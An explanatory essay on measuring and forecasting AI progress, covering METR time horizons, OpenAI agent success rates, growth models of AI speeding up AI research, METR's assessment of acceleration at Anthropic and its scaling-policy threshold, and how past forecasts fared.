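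A second reply is that AI sometimes achieves more on a large, well-specified project than a workplace horizon of a few minutes would suggest. METR tested this with a public competition to train a small language model as fast as possible. Volunteers had already cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* explains that people needed roughly 16 hours of work for each further 1% improvement in speed, mostly because they spent much of their time on ideas that failed. Working alone, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 managed about 1.5%, which would have taken people about 24 hours at that rate.

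This was real research with a clear score, and the result is far beyond 16 minutes of human work. But one success doesn't show that AI would succeed 80% of the time. Getting the result with AI was also expensive. METR estimated the budget up to which each of the six models it tested gives better value than people, and the estimates ranged from nothing to $3,300. Two older models made no real progress. A precise goal helps AI, but finding new ideas was still hard even when anyone could measure whether they worked.

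### What else affects workplace figures

Success rates at work depend on what people ask AI to do as well as on what it can do. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that part of its agents' improvement may come from changes in which tasks researchers delegate. Progress could look faster than it is if researchers learn which tasks agents do well and assign more of those, or slower if they trust better agents with harder work.

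An agent's overall success rate in real work can understate its progress if people give better agents harder tasks. Suppose an agent succeeds at 60% of tidy tasks and 20% of messy ones, and one task in five is messy. Its overall success rate is 52%. Its successor succeeds at 80% of tidy tasks and 40% of messy ones, but researchers now trust it with more difficult work, so three tasks in five are messy. Its overall success rate is 56%. Anyone who compared only the overall rates would conclude that progress had almost stopped, even though the success rate rose by 20 percentage points on both kinds of task.

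OpenAI's success rates do differ this much between types of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of requests to monitor training runs, 35% of requests to launch them, and 25% of requests to write code for the systems that run finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports success rates for broader categories from August to October: 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. A modest change in the mix of work could therefore move the overall success rate by several points, which is enough to greatly change the 80% horizon's growth rate.

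Working habits changed over the same period. By October the median OpenAI researcher was running agents for 11 times as many hours as in May, and two-thirds of researchers ran at least four agents at once at busy times. Someone who supervises several agents probably gives each one shorter instructions and less help. Agents may also fail because they lack permission to use a system or don't know something that every employee knows. A company can fix these problems without a better model, so such failures are weak evidence of the model's ability.

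Developers' choices also distorted the METR study that put AI's uplift at 1.04 to 1.2. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), some participants refused to submit tasks they expected AI to speed up, and many others worked on several tasks at once with AI agents, which made the time spent on each task hard to interpret.

Workplace figures may also make AI look better than it is. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) notes that OpenAI's researchers rarely assigned high-level planning to agents. The success rates are therefore weak evidence of whether AI could choose a research direction, which a Superhuman AI Researcher would have to do well. Naam is right to prefer data from real work for measuring what AI contributes today, but data from a changing workplace are not clearly better than a test for measuring how fast AI's ability is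 growing.

### New versions of tests and shared sources

*Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) examined the public evidence behind AI forecasts up to 12 August 2026. Costa had planned to build his own forecast linking the computing power used in training to what models could do, but he gave up because only seven of the 62 systems in his sample had both a published estimate of training compute and a METR time horizon. AI companies rarely disclose the computing power behind their best closed models, and METR had not measured any of the open models in the sample.

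Costa also compared the two versions of METR's task suite, using seven models that METR had tested on both. One doubling of the horizon on the old version equalled about 1.2 doublings on the new one, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.02 to 1.39, so the new version did not change every horizon by the same factor. For the same models, a trend with a doubling time of 207 days on the old version would have a doubling time of about 172 days on the new one. Part of the acceleration that METR reported in January 2026 may therefore come from the new tasks.

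Seven models are too few for a firm conclusion. Costa estimates that reliably detecting a 10% difference in growth would take about 31 models tested on both versions. A drop from 207 days to 89 is also much too large for the change of suite alone to explain.

The audit's other main finding is that the evidence comes from few sources. METR's latest suite supplied 52 of the 71 measurements in Costa's record, or 73%. He squared each source's share and added the squares, which gave 0.542. Two equal sources would give 0.5, so the record is as concentrated as if it came from 1.85 equal sources (1 divided by 0.542). If METR's tasks favour AI, all 52 measurements share the error, and a forecaster who treats them as independent will be far too confident.

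Costa chose many of the systems because he needed them for a forecast using METR's horizons, so METR's large share partly reflects how he built the sample, which he says isn't a census. But the dependence he describes also affects Naam's comparison. The horizons Naam derives from the ECI rest on METR's measurements, so he is comparing OpenAI's data with METR's and has no third measurement to show which of them changed.

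Naam mentions that OpenAI, too, updated its measurement method between its September and November reports, so anyone measuring growth should take the starting and final figures from the same report. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) adds that OpenAI's internal version of the ECI has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with 14 in Epoch AI's own estimate since late 2024. By Naam's rule of five points per doubling, these rates imply doubling times of 3.7 and 4.3 months, a difference that would itself create a slowly changing gap between the two measures.

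### Telling a fixed gap from a widening one

Comparing how quickly successive models improve on a fixed test and on a fixed set of real tasks would settle whether test results predict performance in real work.

A company could save several hundred requests that its researchers gave to agents in one month, with the code and documents as they were at the time. People familiar with the work would attempt a sample to find out how long the tasks take and which are impossible. The company would then give the saved requests to every new model. Staff who didn't know which model had done the work would decide whether they would accept it from a colleague. METR would test the same models on a fixed suite of tasks.

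If both horizons double at the same rate, the ratio between them stays constant. If the test horizon doubles every 3.6 months and the horizon on saved requests doubles every six, the ratio doubles every nine months. Researchers should compare the horizons at 50% success, where a few impossible tasks or careless mistakes matter less than at higher success rates.

It would take about a year to tell clearly whether the gap is widening. With those two doubling times, the gap would grow by only 36% in four months but by a factor of 2.5 in twelve. METR says its horizons have typically been uncertain by a factor of about two in each direction, although comparisons between models are somewhat more precise. The four months from June to October were therefore too short to show a widening gap unless progress on real work had almost stopped, and on the 50% figures it had not.

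## Whether AI's help in building AI speeds up further progress

OpenAI's workplace figures and METR's tests show how fast AI has improved so far. Many forecasts for 2027 and 2028 assume it will soon improve faster because AI helps build its own successors.

Suppose a milestone is three years away at the pace AI was improving before October 2025. Counting from the start of November 2026, it would arrive on these dates:

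| What happens to the pace | Milestone arrives |
|---|---|
| Returns to the old pace at once | November 2029 |
| Twice the old pace for six months, then the old pace | May 2029 |
| Stays at twice the old pace | May 2028 |
| Starts at twice the old pace and doubles every six months | August 2027 |

Two forecasters could agree on how good AI is today and how far it has to go, yet give dates more than two years apart. Anyone who expects a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) in 2027 is probably assuming something like the last row.

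AI-attributable acceleration is the factor by which AI's contribution speeds up AI progress as a whole. It is usually much smaller than uplift, because progress also depends on computing power and improvements get harder to find.

### When better AI makes progress accelerate

The AI Futures Model's equation for software progress also works as a simple growth model:

growth rate of S = R / S^β

S is software efficiency, R is research effort and β sets how quickly further improvements get harder. Both S and R equal 1 today.

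Now suppose that better AI adds to research effort, so that R = S^α. The number α is roughly the percentage by which research effort rises when software efficiency rises by 1%. The equation becomes:

growth rate of S = S^(α − β)

If α is larger than β, growth speeds up as S rises. If α is smaller, growth slows down. Each doubling of S takes 2^(β − α) times as long as the one before. With β = 1 and a first doubling that takes 6 months, the next doublings take this many months:

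| | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α = 1.3 (feedback wins) | 6.0 | 4.9 | 4.0 | 3.2 | 2.6 | 20.7 |
| α = 0.7 (harder problems win) | 6.0 | 7.4 | 9.1 | 11.2 | 13.8 | 47.5 |

In the upper row, infinitely many doublings would fit into 32 months. That can't happen, so something outside the equation would eventually have to stop the growth. In the lower row, AI still helps a lot, because with no help from AI and no new staff, each doubling would take twice as long as the last. So evidence that AI speeds up research doesn't by itself show that progress will keep accelerating.

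Companies also hire more people and buy more chips, which keeps growth in the lower row from fading. If these human inputs grow at a steady rate and α is below β, software efficiency eventually grows 1 / (1 − α/β) times as fast as it would without AI's help. With β at 1, that is 3.3 times as fast if α is 0.7 and twice as fast if α is 0.5, but in both cases the growth rate then stays constant. The ratio α/β measures the strength of the feedback, and once it passes 1, progress accelerates by itself.

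AI progress can also speed up further progress through revenue, because companies spend what they earn from better AI on more computing power. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, puts the revenue growth of the leading companies at 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025 and an annualized 8 times in 2026. Most of this rise in the growth rate could have happened without any single company growing faster than before. OpenAI has been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so total revenue grows faster as Anthropic's share of it rises.

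### The limit set by experiments

A common way to include the computing power that experiments need is to make research effort the product of two inputs that matter equally:

R = √(L × C)

L is research labour, done by people and AI together, and C is the computing power available for experiments. If C stays fixed, quadrupling L only doubles R.

This can reverse the outcome. If the 1.3 in the table describes how labour, rather than total research effort, grows with software efficiency, then with C fixed, research effort grows with an exponent of only 0.65. That is below β, so the accelerating case becomes a slowing one. For progress to accelerate without more computing power, labour would have to rise by more than 2% for every 1% rise in software efficiency.

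Under the square-root formula, a company can still make up for any shortage of computing power with enough labour, but under a stricter model it could not. If half of a project's time is spent waiting for experiments that AI can't shorten, even infinitely fast researchers would finish it only twice as fast. But more efficient software reduces the computing power each experiment needs, and researchers with better judgement need fewer experiments. Nobody outside the companies has good data on how these effects balance.

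### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff had access to such data and studied how much AI was accelerating research at Anthropic. They published the results on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

According to METR's summary, which Mowshowitz quotes on thezvi, Anthropic showed METR test scores for unreleased models, past gains in algorithmic efficiency, the computing power used for training, staff numbers, spending on AI agents and surveys of how much AI helped each team. METR also interviewed about 15 key employees and met often with two researchers who specialize in measuring how much AI speeds up progress. Anthropic refused a few requests, and METR did not have unrestricted access to its systems or unreleased models.

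Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast on the AECI since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's broader judgement, which covers only well-specified tasks, is that progress is about twice as fast as it was from March 2024 to October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast is also plausible.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). The 80% applies to the increase in pace. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, the increase is 0.9, and 80% of that is about 0.7. AI would then account for a speedup of about 1.7 times, the same factor that Lifland and colleagues estimated from METR's report. METR thinks other causes probably played a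 large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

Employees told METR that AI mostly speeds up research by assisting people, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous work will soon matter more. That would affect the growth model. The number of people limits research labour while they have to direct and check everything, but once AI can work alone, a company can add labour by running more copies of it.

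METR also looked for bottlenecks that might stop progress in the next 12 months, such as a shortage of training data or of computing power for experiments, and found no significant ones. It isn't confident in this finding, because its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as Anthropic gave it more detailed information.

### How firm the doubling is

The size of the acceleration depends on which models and methods go into the calculation:

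| Basis | Estimated pace compared with before |
|---|---|
| AECI, Anthropic's models including unreleased ones | 1.9 |
| AECI, as given earlier in the Claude Haiku 5.5 system card | 1.7 |
| Other ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Other developers' models included | 1.4 |

The Haiku figure is lower because it left out some newer unreleased models that METR included. The Indian Express reports that METR calls them Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, and that Anthropic finished training them between July and October 2026. The recent estimate relies heavily on these few models. Mowshowitz accepts that someone looking only at released models could argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate.

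The drop to 1.4 has at least two possible explanations. Anthropic may have improved unusually fast because it was catching up with its competitors, in which case its acceleration is weaker evidence about the whole field. Or the other companies may also have much better models that they haven't released, in which case 1.4 is too low. METR can't tell from its access to Anthropic which explanation is right.

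The acceleration factor compares recent growth with earlier growth, and METR warns that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. If that earlier rate was a fifth below normal, using the normal rate instead lowers the factor from 1.9 to 1.5. The AECI's focus on easily checked tasks might also make the estimate too high. But METR might be underestimating the acceleration, because some growth rates have risen further recently and AI's real-world effects have sometimes grown faster than the index.

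METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR says readers of the public version have to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal. Anthropic cofounder Sam McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but defends them because the details are commercially sensitive and might show other developers how to go faster.

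This defence is reasonable for details about training methods, but outsiders still can't tell whether the redacted evidence would persuade them. METR says that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine them. A reader with full access might therefore have reached a different conclusion.

METR's conclusion is more credible because it went against the team's earlier expectations. The team had thought a substantial acceleration would be surprising, because without faster growth in computing power, research effort would have to increase remarkably to overcome diminishing returns. Most of the staff on the project changed their minds after seeing the internal data. METR also accepts no payment from AI companies, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown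 calls*, although the companies give it access to their models and free use of them.

### Twelve times as productive, twice as fast

In informal Slack polls, employees who used Anthropic's best internal model said in October that it made them about 12 times as productive on average. A few months earlier, employees using Claude Mythos 5 had reported about half that. If the October figure is right, it may seem odd that the company's progress only doubled.

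In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) explains why a doubling should require a much larger uplift. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and didn't see the unredacted report. Her argument uses the same factors as the growth model.

Part of AI progress comes from using more computing power for training, and that part did not speed up, so better software has to account for the whole acceleration. If training compute provided 40% of the old growth and software 60%, doubling the total requires software to grow (2 − 0.4) / 0.6, or about 2.7, times as fast. Cotra's range is 2.5 to 3, which matches a training compute share of between a third and a half of the old growth. She widens this to 2 to 3 because the size of the acceleration and AI's part in it are uncertain.

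Better software depends on both labour and experiments. If they matter equally, making software growth two to three times as fast requires a labour uplift equal to the square of that increase, or 4 to 9 times.

Finally, faster progress uses up the easy improvements sooner. Suppose several months of extra progress have made further gains 20% harder. Keeping up the pace then takes 20% more research effort, which requires 44% more labour and raises the uplift needed from 7 to 10. Cotra's rough estimate of the uplift needed today is also about 10. She compares it to every researcher living ten days for each day that passes outside. Ten times as many researchers would achieve less, because large teams lose time to coordination.

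Her figure of 10 is close to the 12 that employees reported, but this agreement is weaker than it looks. The same calculation gives very different answers across METR's range, even before allowing for diminishing returns:

| Overall pace | Software growth needed | Uplift needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.5 times | 2.3 |
| 1.4 times | 1.7 times | 2.8 |
| 1.9 times | 2.5 times | 6.3 |
| 3 times | 4.3 times | 19 |

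The required uplift also depends on the weight given to labour. If labour counts for 70% of research effort and experiments for 30%, doubling overall progress requires an uplift of about 4. If the weights are reversed, it requires an uplift of 26.

METR treats the Slack polls as very weak evidence because employees put little effort into their answers and speeding up individuals is different from speeding up a company. It had already criticized an earlier employee survey in its May review of Anthropic's February risk report, finding that the survey showed little about the level of risk, partly because of its sample size and the framing of its questions (METR, 2026). METR also objected that Anthropic's argument overlooked that progress could accelerate greatly before AI could fully automate research. The November assessment suggests this objection was a good one, since progress appears to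 have doubled while AI was still mostly an assistant.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* raised similar doubts about the fourfold uplift that employees had reported in April. Redwood asked Anthropic to say what employees were asked, how long they spent answering, and whether senior staff believed the result. These details matter because an employee might reasonably count work she would never have done without AI. An agent might produce twelve charts in the time she used to need for one, but perhaps only one of them affects her next decision.

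Records of work avoid some of these problems. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, each engineer contributed eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as before, though the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026) argues that the increase still implies an uplift above 2 from coding agents alone. For example, if coding and a researcher's other work contribute equally to her output, eight times as much code gives an uplift of √8, or about 2.8. Kwa assumes that the code is as good as before and no wordier, but agents may well write longer code than people do. Some of his colleagues at METR disagree with him.

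Calculating progress from uplift doesn't settle the question either. Before allowing for diminishing returns, and with equal weights for labour and experiments, an uplift of 4 makes overall progress 1.6 times as fast, and an uplift of 12 makes it 2.5 times as fast. Both results are within METR's range of 1.3 to 3, so employees could be overstating their uplift threefold without contradicting METR's finding.

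### Whether the acceleration will feed itself

Cotra is more worried about what happens after AI doubles the pace of progress. If that AI soon produces AI that doubles the pace again, she writes, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year.

In the growth model, going from twice the old pace to four times requires software to grow 6 times as fast as it used to. Uplift would have to rise about fivefold, from 7 to 36, before allowing for diminishing returns. If true uplift doubles every four months, in line with the recent polls, that would take a little over nine months. Cotra's scenario therefore requires only that the trend employees report continue. But it depends on the polls being right about growth, and the easy improvements would also run out faster at the higher pace.

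Benjamin Todd reaches a similar date by another method. In a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, he extends Anthropic's data on how much of its research Claude leads. On that trend, Claude would be leading the company's research by mid-2027, and the research might be close to fully automated by the end of that year. A common weakness of such extrapolations is that the last tasks may be the hardest to automate. Under the square-root formula, the company would still have to wait for experiments even if its research were fully automated.

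A single year of faster progress is weak evidence of a self-sustaining loop. Suppose a company starts using AI agents and its research effort jumps to 2.7 times the old level, but the agents then stop improving. With β = 1, software efficiency would at first grow 2.7 times as fast. As problems got harder, growth would fall back to its old rate, though the company would stay permanently ahead of where it would have been. In the first year, this might look much like the start of a runaway acceleration. The jump in released models with Claude Mythos would fit a one-off gain like this, but the later unreleased models are evidence for something more lasting.

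Economic modelling offers some reasons for doubt. In July, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham discussed a new paper on whether feedback could be strong enough to sustain itself, in a short research post in METR's *Notes*. In September, Cunningham and colleagues found that the feedback loops were not yet self-sustaining. METR published its assessment later, but the two findings are compatible, because AI can double the pace of progress while the strength of the feedback is still below 1, the level at which it would sustain itself.

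Naam thinks the loops would have to become 5 to 10 times stronger to pass the threshold. If he means strength as the growth model defines it, α/β is now between 0.1 and 0.2, and AI's help would in the long run make software improve only 1.1 to 1.25 times as fast. If the new pace lasts, however, METR's finding implies that software will keep growing 2.7 times as fast. That corresponds to a strength of about 0.63, which would have to increase only by a factor of 1.6 to pass the threshold.

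Both estimates could be reasonable if much of what METR measured was a temporary surge. New measurements should distinguish them fairly soon. If the gain was a one-off, growth in the AECI should gradually return towards its old rate during 2027. If feedback is strong, growth should stay near twice that rate or keep rising, even if Anthropic doesn't speed up its hiring or chip purchases. Rising growth would not prove that the strength of the feedback had passed 1, because growth also rises for a while as it approaches a higher steady level.

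### Anthropic's own threshold

Anthropic has a formal threshold for this kind of acceleration in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safety measures it will take as its models become more dangerous. Cotra explains that, under the July 2026 version, the threshold is met when Anthropic observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to research, and the increase plausibly comes from AI automating research, not from more computing power or other inputs.

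In September, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the technical report released with the model, found no sustained doubling. According to Mowshowitz, the card estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. In early November, the company wrote in its filing to sell shares to the public that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Based on her reading of METR's report, Cotra thinks the company has already met it.

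Whether she is right depends partly on how one interprets the policy. METR's estimate of 1.9 is just under 2, but its confidence interval extends well above 2. METR compared recent progress with average growth from March 2024 to October 2025, while the policy refers to the fastest sustained rate, which may have been higher. If AI alone must account for a doubling, an acceleration of 1.7 attributable to AI is too small. But the policy requires only that AI be a plausible explanation, and a company that *expects* a doubling already meets the first condition. Anthropic would find it hard to argue that it doesn't expect one when growth is 1.9 times the old rate and no bottleneck is apparent.

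Anthropic's public statements have tended to lag behind its internal data. METR compared the company's public August risk report with the private version and other internal evidence, and concluded that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration taking place. Some lag is natural when the newest models are unreleased, but an understated figure also makes the threshold look further away.

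OpenAI says it is making strong progress towards its goal of a model that can do AI research by March 2028. This claim doesn't measure how much AI speeds up OpenAI's work now, so it can't confirm or contradict METR's findings about Anthropic.

McCandlish said on 5 November that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, although it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research. In his statement, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he promised that Anthropic would share its own analysis in the coming weeks, including where it stands against the policy. Anthropic would need to state the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much for others to judge where it stands, and competitors would learn very little from that figure about how to go faster.

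## Which short-range forecasts have come true

Forecasters made many predictions for 2025 and 2026, and enough of the deadlines have passed to show how accurate those predictions were. Nobody will know until well into 2027 whether progress at Anthropic stays at twice its old pace.

Most forecasters expected slower progress than occurred. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts by superforecasters, AI researchers, company executives and himself with 18 months of results, and found that, for the most part, only the executives had been too optimistic. The table combines his comparison with a survey analysed by Epoch AI, the scenario AI 2027, Ajeya Cotra's forecasts on the blog Planned Obsolescence, and the yearly State of AI Report's (2026) record of its own predictions. Revenue is annualized (one month's revenue multiplied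 by twelve).

| Forecaster | Made | Quantity | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey of 421 people (median) | About December 2024 | SWE-bench Verified, end of 2025 | 88% | 81% |
| Same survey | About December 2024 | Cybench, end of 2025 | 62% | 82% |
| Same survey | About December 2024 | FrontierMath, end of 2025 | 40% | 41% |
| Same survey | About December 2024 | Revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
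| AI researchers (median) | December 2024 | AI solves a major open mathematics problem | About 2054 | Apparently September 2026 |
| AI 2027 | April 2025 | SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| AI 2027 | April 2025 | Leading company's revenue, September 2026 | $38 billion | About $65 billion |
| Todd | 2025 | FrontierMath, end of 2026 | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| Todd | 2025 | LiveCodeBench Pro, end of 2026 | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
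| Most LEAP panellists | August 2025 or later | 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3 hours | Reached in April 2026 |
| Superforecasters | August 2025 or later | Revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Cotra | January 2026 | 50% time horizon, end of 2026 | 24 hours | About 12 hours by February |
| Dario Amodei | 2025 | AI writes 90% of code | Within six months | Missed |
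| Elon Musk | By 2025 | AGI | End of 2025 | Missed |
| State of AI Report | 2018–2025 | 69 yearly predictions | | 33 hits, 13 partials, 23 misses |

### The survey for 2025

AI Digest recruited the 421 forecasters mostly through X and its own newsletter. Half expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and few groups expected faster progress. Three-quarters thought there was more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something as bad as human extinction.

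Their median forecasts for benchmarks were fairly good. On RE-Bench, METR's set of AI research tasks, the median forecast was 1.1, where 1 matches a strong human solution, and the best reported score was 1.13. The median forecasts were 13 points too low on OSWorld, a test of simple computer use, and 20 points too low on Cybench, which uses tasks from professional hacking contests. Some forecasters had expected companies to keep quiet about high hacking scores to avoid scrutiny. Others had called Cybench hard without extrapolating from past scores.

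The forecasters overestimated only one benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems. They argued that the tasks suited reasoning models and that companies worked hard to do well on this test. Epoch AI broadly agrees with these arguments and finds the miss slightly puzzling. When it ran many models on the benchmark, 87% of the problems were solved by at least one of them, so a single model would have had to do slightly better than all of them combined to score 88%.

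The forecasters did much worse on revenue, which was almost double their median. Part of the error came from the survey form, which gave a starting figure of $4.7 billion based on OpenAI's revenue in August 2024. By the end of that year the true total was about $6.4 billion. The median forecaster expected revenue to grow by a factor of 3.4, which would have given about $22 billion from the correct starting point. It actually grew by a factor of about 4.8.

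The survey also covered the levels of risk that OpenAI assigns to its own models. The median forecaster gave a 60% chance that the level for cybersecurity would rise in 2025, 65% for autonomy, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. All three rose. The average Brier score for these forecasts was 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time (lower is better), though three questions are too few to judge anyone by. The 30% forecast was the furthest off because many forecasters considered whether AI could invent new threats and overlooked how much it could help people with only basic training.

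### How fast AI 2027 is coming true

AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) converts the scenario's numerical predictions into a "pace of progress". A pace of 1 means real progress is as fast as in the scenario, and 0.5 means it is half as fast.

OpenAI was valued at $300 billion when AI 2027 appeared in April 2025. In the scenario, the leading company reached $500 billion in June. OpenAI was worth that much in October, so the increase took about six months instead of two, roughly a third of the predicted pace.

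In February 2026, the AI Futures Project combined 15 such predictions into an overall pace of about 65%. It averaged the predictions within each category, then averaged the categories, which gave 58–66% depending on whether it used means or medians. Without the categories, the 15 predictions have a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. These figures are higher because seven of the predictions concern computing power, which mostly grew on schedule. The group thinks computing power is a poorer guide to AI's abilities than the other categories. Averaging by category is reasonable, and less flattering to the group, but the overall figure depends heavily on that choice.

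Besides the valuation, three items lower the average:

- Scores on SWE-bench Verified rose by 2.5 percentage points by mid-2025, when the scenario had them rising by 13.
- AI's uplift to software research was behind, mainly because the group had overestimated the uplift in early 2025.
- The largest training run had probably not grown much since GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, though companies disclose too little for anyone to be sure.

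OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the forecast, at about $20 billion compared with a predicted $18 billion. METR's 80% time horizon grew 1.04 times as fast as in a central run of the group's April 2025 model, but only 0.66 times as fast as in the faulty graph the group published with the scenario.

The group judged most of the descriptive predictions to be on pace, including one that AI agents would impress in demonstrations but be unreliable in practice. One clear miss was the top company's lead over its rivals, which was three to nine months in the scenario but in reality seemed to be two months at most among the top American companies.

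Todd notes that by August 2026 the group put the overall pace at 70–90% of the scenario's. If both gradings measured the pace from April 2025 in the same way, a rise from 65% to 80%, the midpoint of the August range, would mean that events in 2026 moved at almost exactly the scenario's speed. The ends of the range give a pace for 2026 alone of between about 0.75 and 1.2 times that speed.

AI 2027 places full automation of coding at the start of 2027, 21 months after its publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, this would take 32 months and happen in December 2027. At 70–90%, it would happen between March and October 2027. These dates assume a constant pace, but progress in the scenario speeds up sharply in 2027 because AI takes over AI research. A good match with the first 16 months is therefore weak evidence about the part that depends on AI speeding up AI research.

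Todd counts AI 2027 among the most accurate forecasts of the period. AI 2027 also expected progress to be slower than in its scenario (a pace below 1), because its median dates were later than the scenario's.

### Cotra's forecasts for 2026

Cotra came third among the 421 people in the survey for 2025, although she too forecast only about $17 billion for revenue. Her forecasts for 2026 mostly continued existing trends. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index was 154 and had been rising by 15.5 points a year, so she forecast 169. The longest 50% time horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes. The trend since 2019 implied a little under 20 hours by the end of 2026, but she forecast 24 because growth might have sped up. She gave a 20% chance of less than 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40.

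Claude Opus 4.6 reached a time horizon of about 12 hours in February. Cotra, in her first review on Planned Obsolescence (2026), didn't take that number literally because its confidence interval was wide. But the model had solved 14 of METR's 19 software tasks longer than 8 hours at least some of the time, and she now guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year. In November, results from METR's harder suite suggested that the best models could do gradable tasks of about a working week, which is above her January median and below her revised guess. The two suites are not directly comparable, so it may never be possible to score her forecast cleanly.

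She had also listed ten tasks and given AI about an 80% chance of managing each of the five easier ones in 2026, and about a 20% chance for each of the harder ones. In August she reviewed them on Planned Obsolescence (2026):

| Area | Easier task (80%) | Status in August | Harder task (20%) | Status in August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player at a new strategy game | Not done |
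| Logistics | Organize a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organize a wedding for 100 guests | Far off |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute video | Close | Make a film of festival quality | Not done |
| Designing games | Write a passable two-hour visual novel | Probably done | Write a ten-hour game as good as a classic | Not done |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad | Done | Write a paper fit for a top journal | Mathematics yes, writing doubtful |

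Cotra concluded that AI was reaching these milestones 30–50% faster than she had predicted. Her conclusion depends on how early in the year AI managed the tasks, since the totals alone don't show faster progress. Her probabilities implied about four successes among the easier tasks and one among the harder ones, and the year could well end with exactly those totals. Her average Brier score would then be 0.16, which is what a perfectly calibrated forecaster would expect from such probabilities. She warns that she chose tasks that are easy to specify, which are easier for AI.

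### Todd's comparison

Benjamin Todd joined the Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel in August 2025. He forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, which was higher than most forecasts, but AI had passed that score by the end of 2025. He expected 97% in 2030, and the score had reached 94% by September 2026. He also badly underestimated how well AI would do on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming.

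He did better on time horizons, where he forecast 6 hours at 80% success and most panellists forecast 3. AI reached 3 hours in April 2026, presumably with Claude Mythos Preview. He thinks only his revenue forecast, $225 billion for the leading companies by the end of 2026, may prove too high. He and most other forecasters were right that AI would have no large effect on economic growth or employment by now.

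In Todd's ranking, superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts did somewhat better, and executives were slightly too optimistic. The ranking covers a single period of unusually fast progress. In such a period, people who expect more from AI score better, whatever their reasons, and the same habit would have put them last in a slow period.

The forecasters in AI Digest's survey predicted the top FrontierMath score at the end of 2025 almost exactly. Todd's forecast for the end of 2026 was lower than theirs for 2025, although he made it at least seven months after most of them had answered. In this case, being willing to expect rapid growth helped more than having newer information.

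### The mathematics surprise

The largest miss was in mathematics. In AI Impacts' survey of December 2024, researchers' median estimate for when AI would solve an important open problem was about 2054. One example of such a problem was any of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute has offered $1 million each since 2000. When the institute announced the prizes, the mathematician Alain Connes called the problems "totally inaccessible to computers", according to Mint's *AI’s mathematics blitz pushes science into strange new territory*.

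On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its models had solved the Navier–Stokes problem in 88 hours. The problem asks whether the equations for the motion of fluids can break down. Todd had given a 7% chance of such a result by the end of 2027. If the proof holds, his forecast scores 0.86, where 1 is the worst possible score. He had thought that producing new ideas might be much harder for AI than solving difficult problems with known answers. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people to predict the result, in a July 2025 forecast that the AI critic Gary Marcus called "pure fantasy".

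Some of the 2026 proofs have been independently verified much more thoroughly than others. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, has the strongest support. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, developed it with Claude and released it on 20 November as about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. The next day the Lean Focused Research Organization and the Mathlib Initiative certified both the statement and the proof, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

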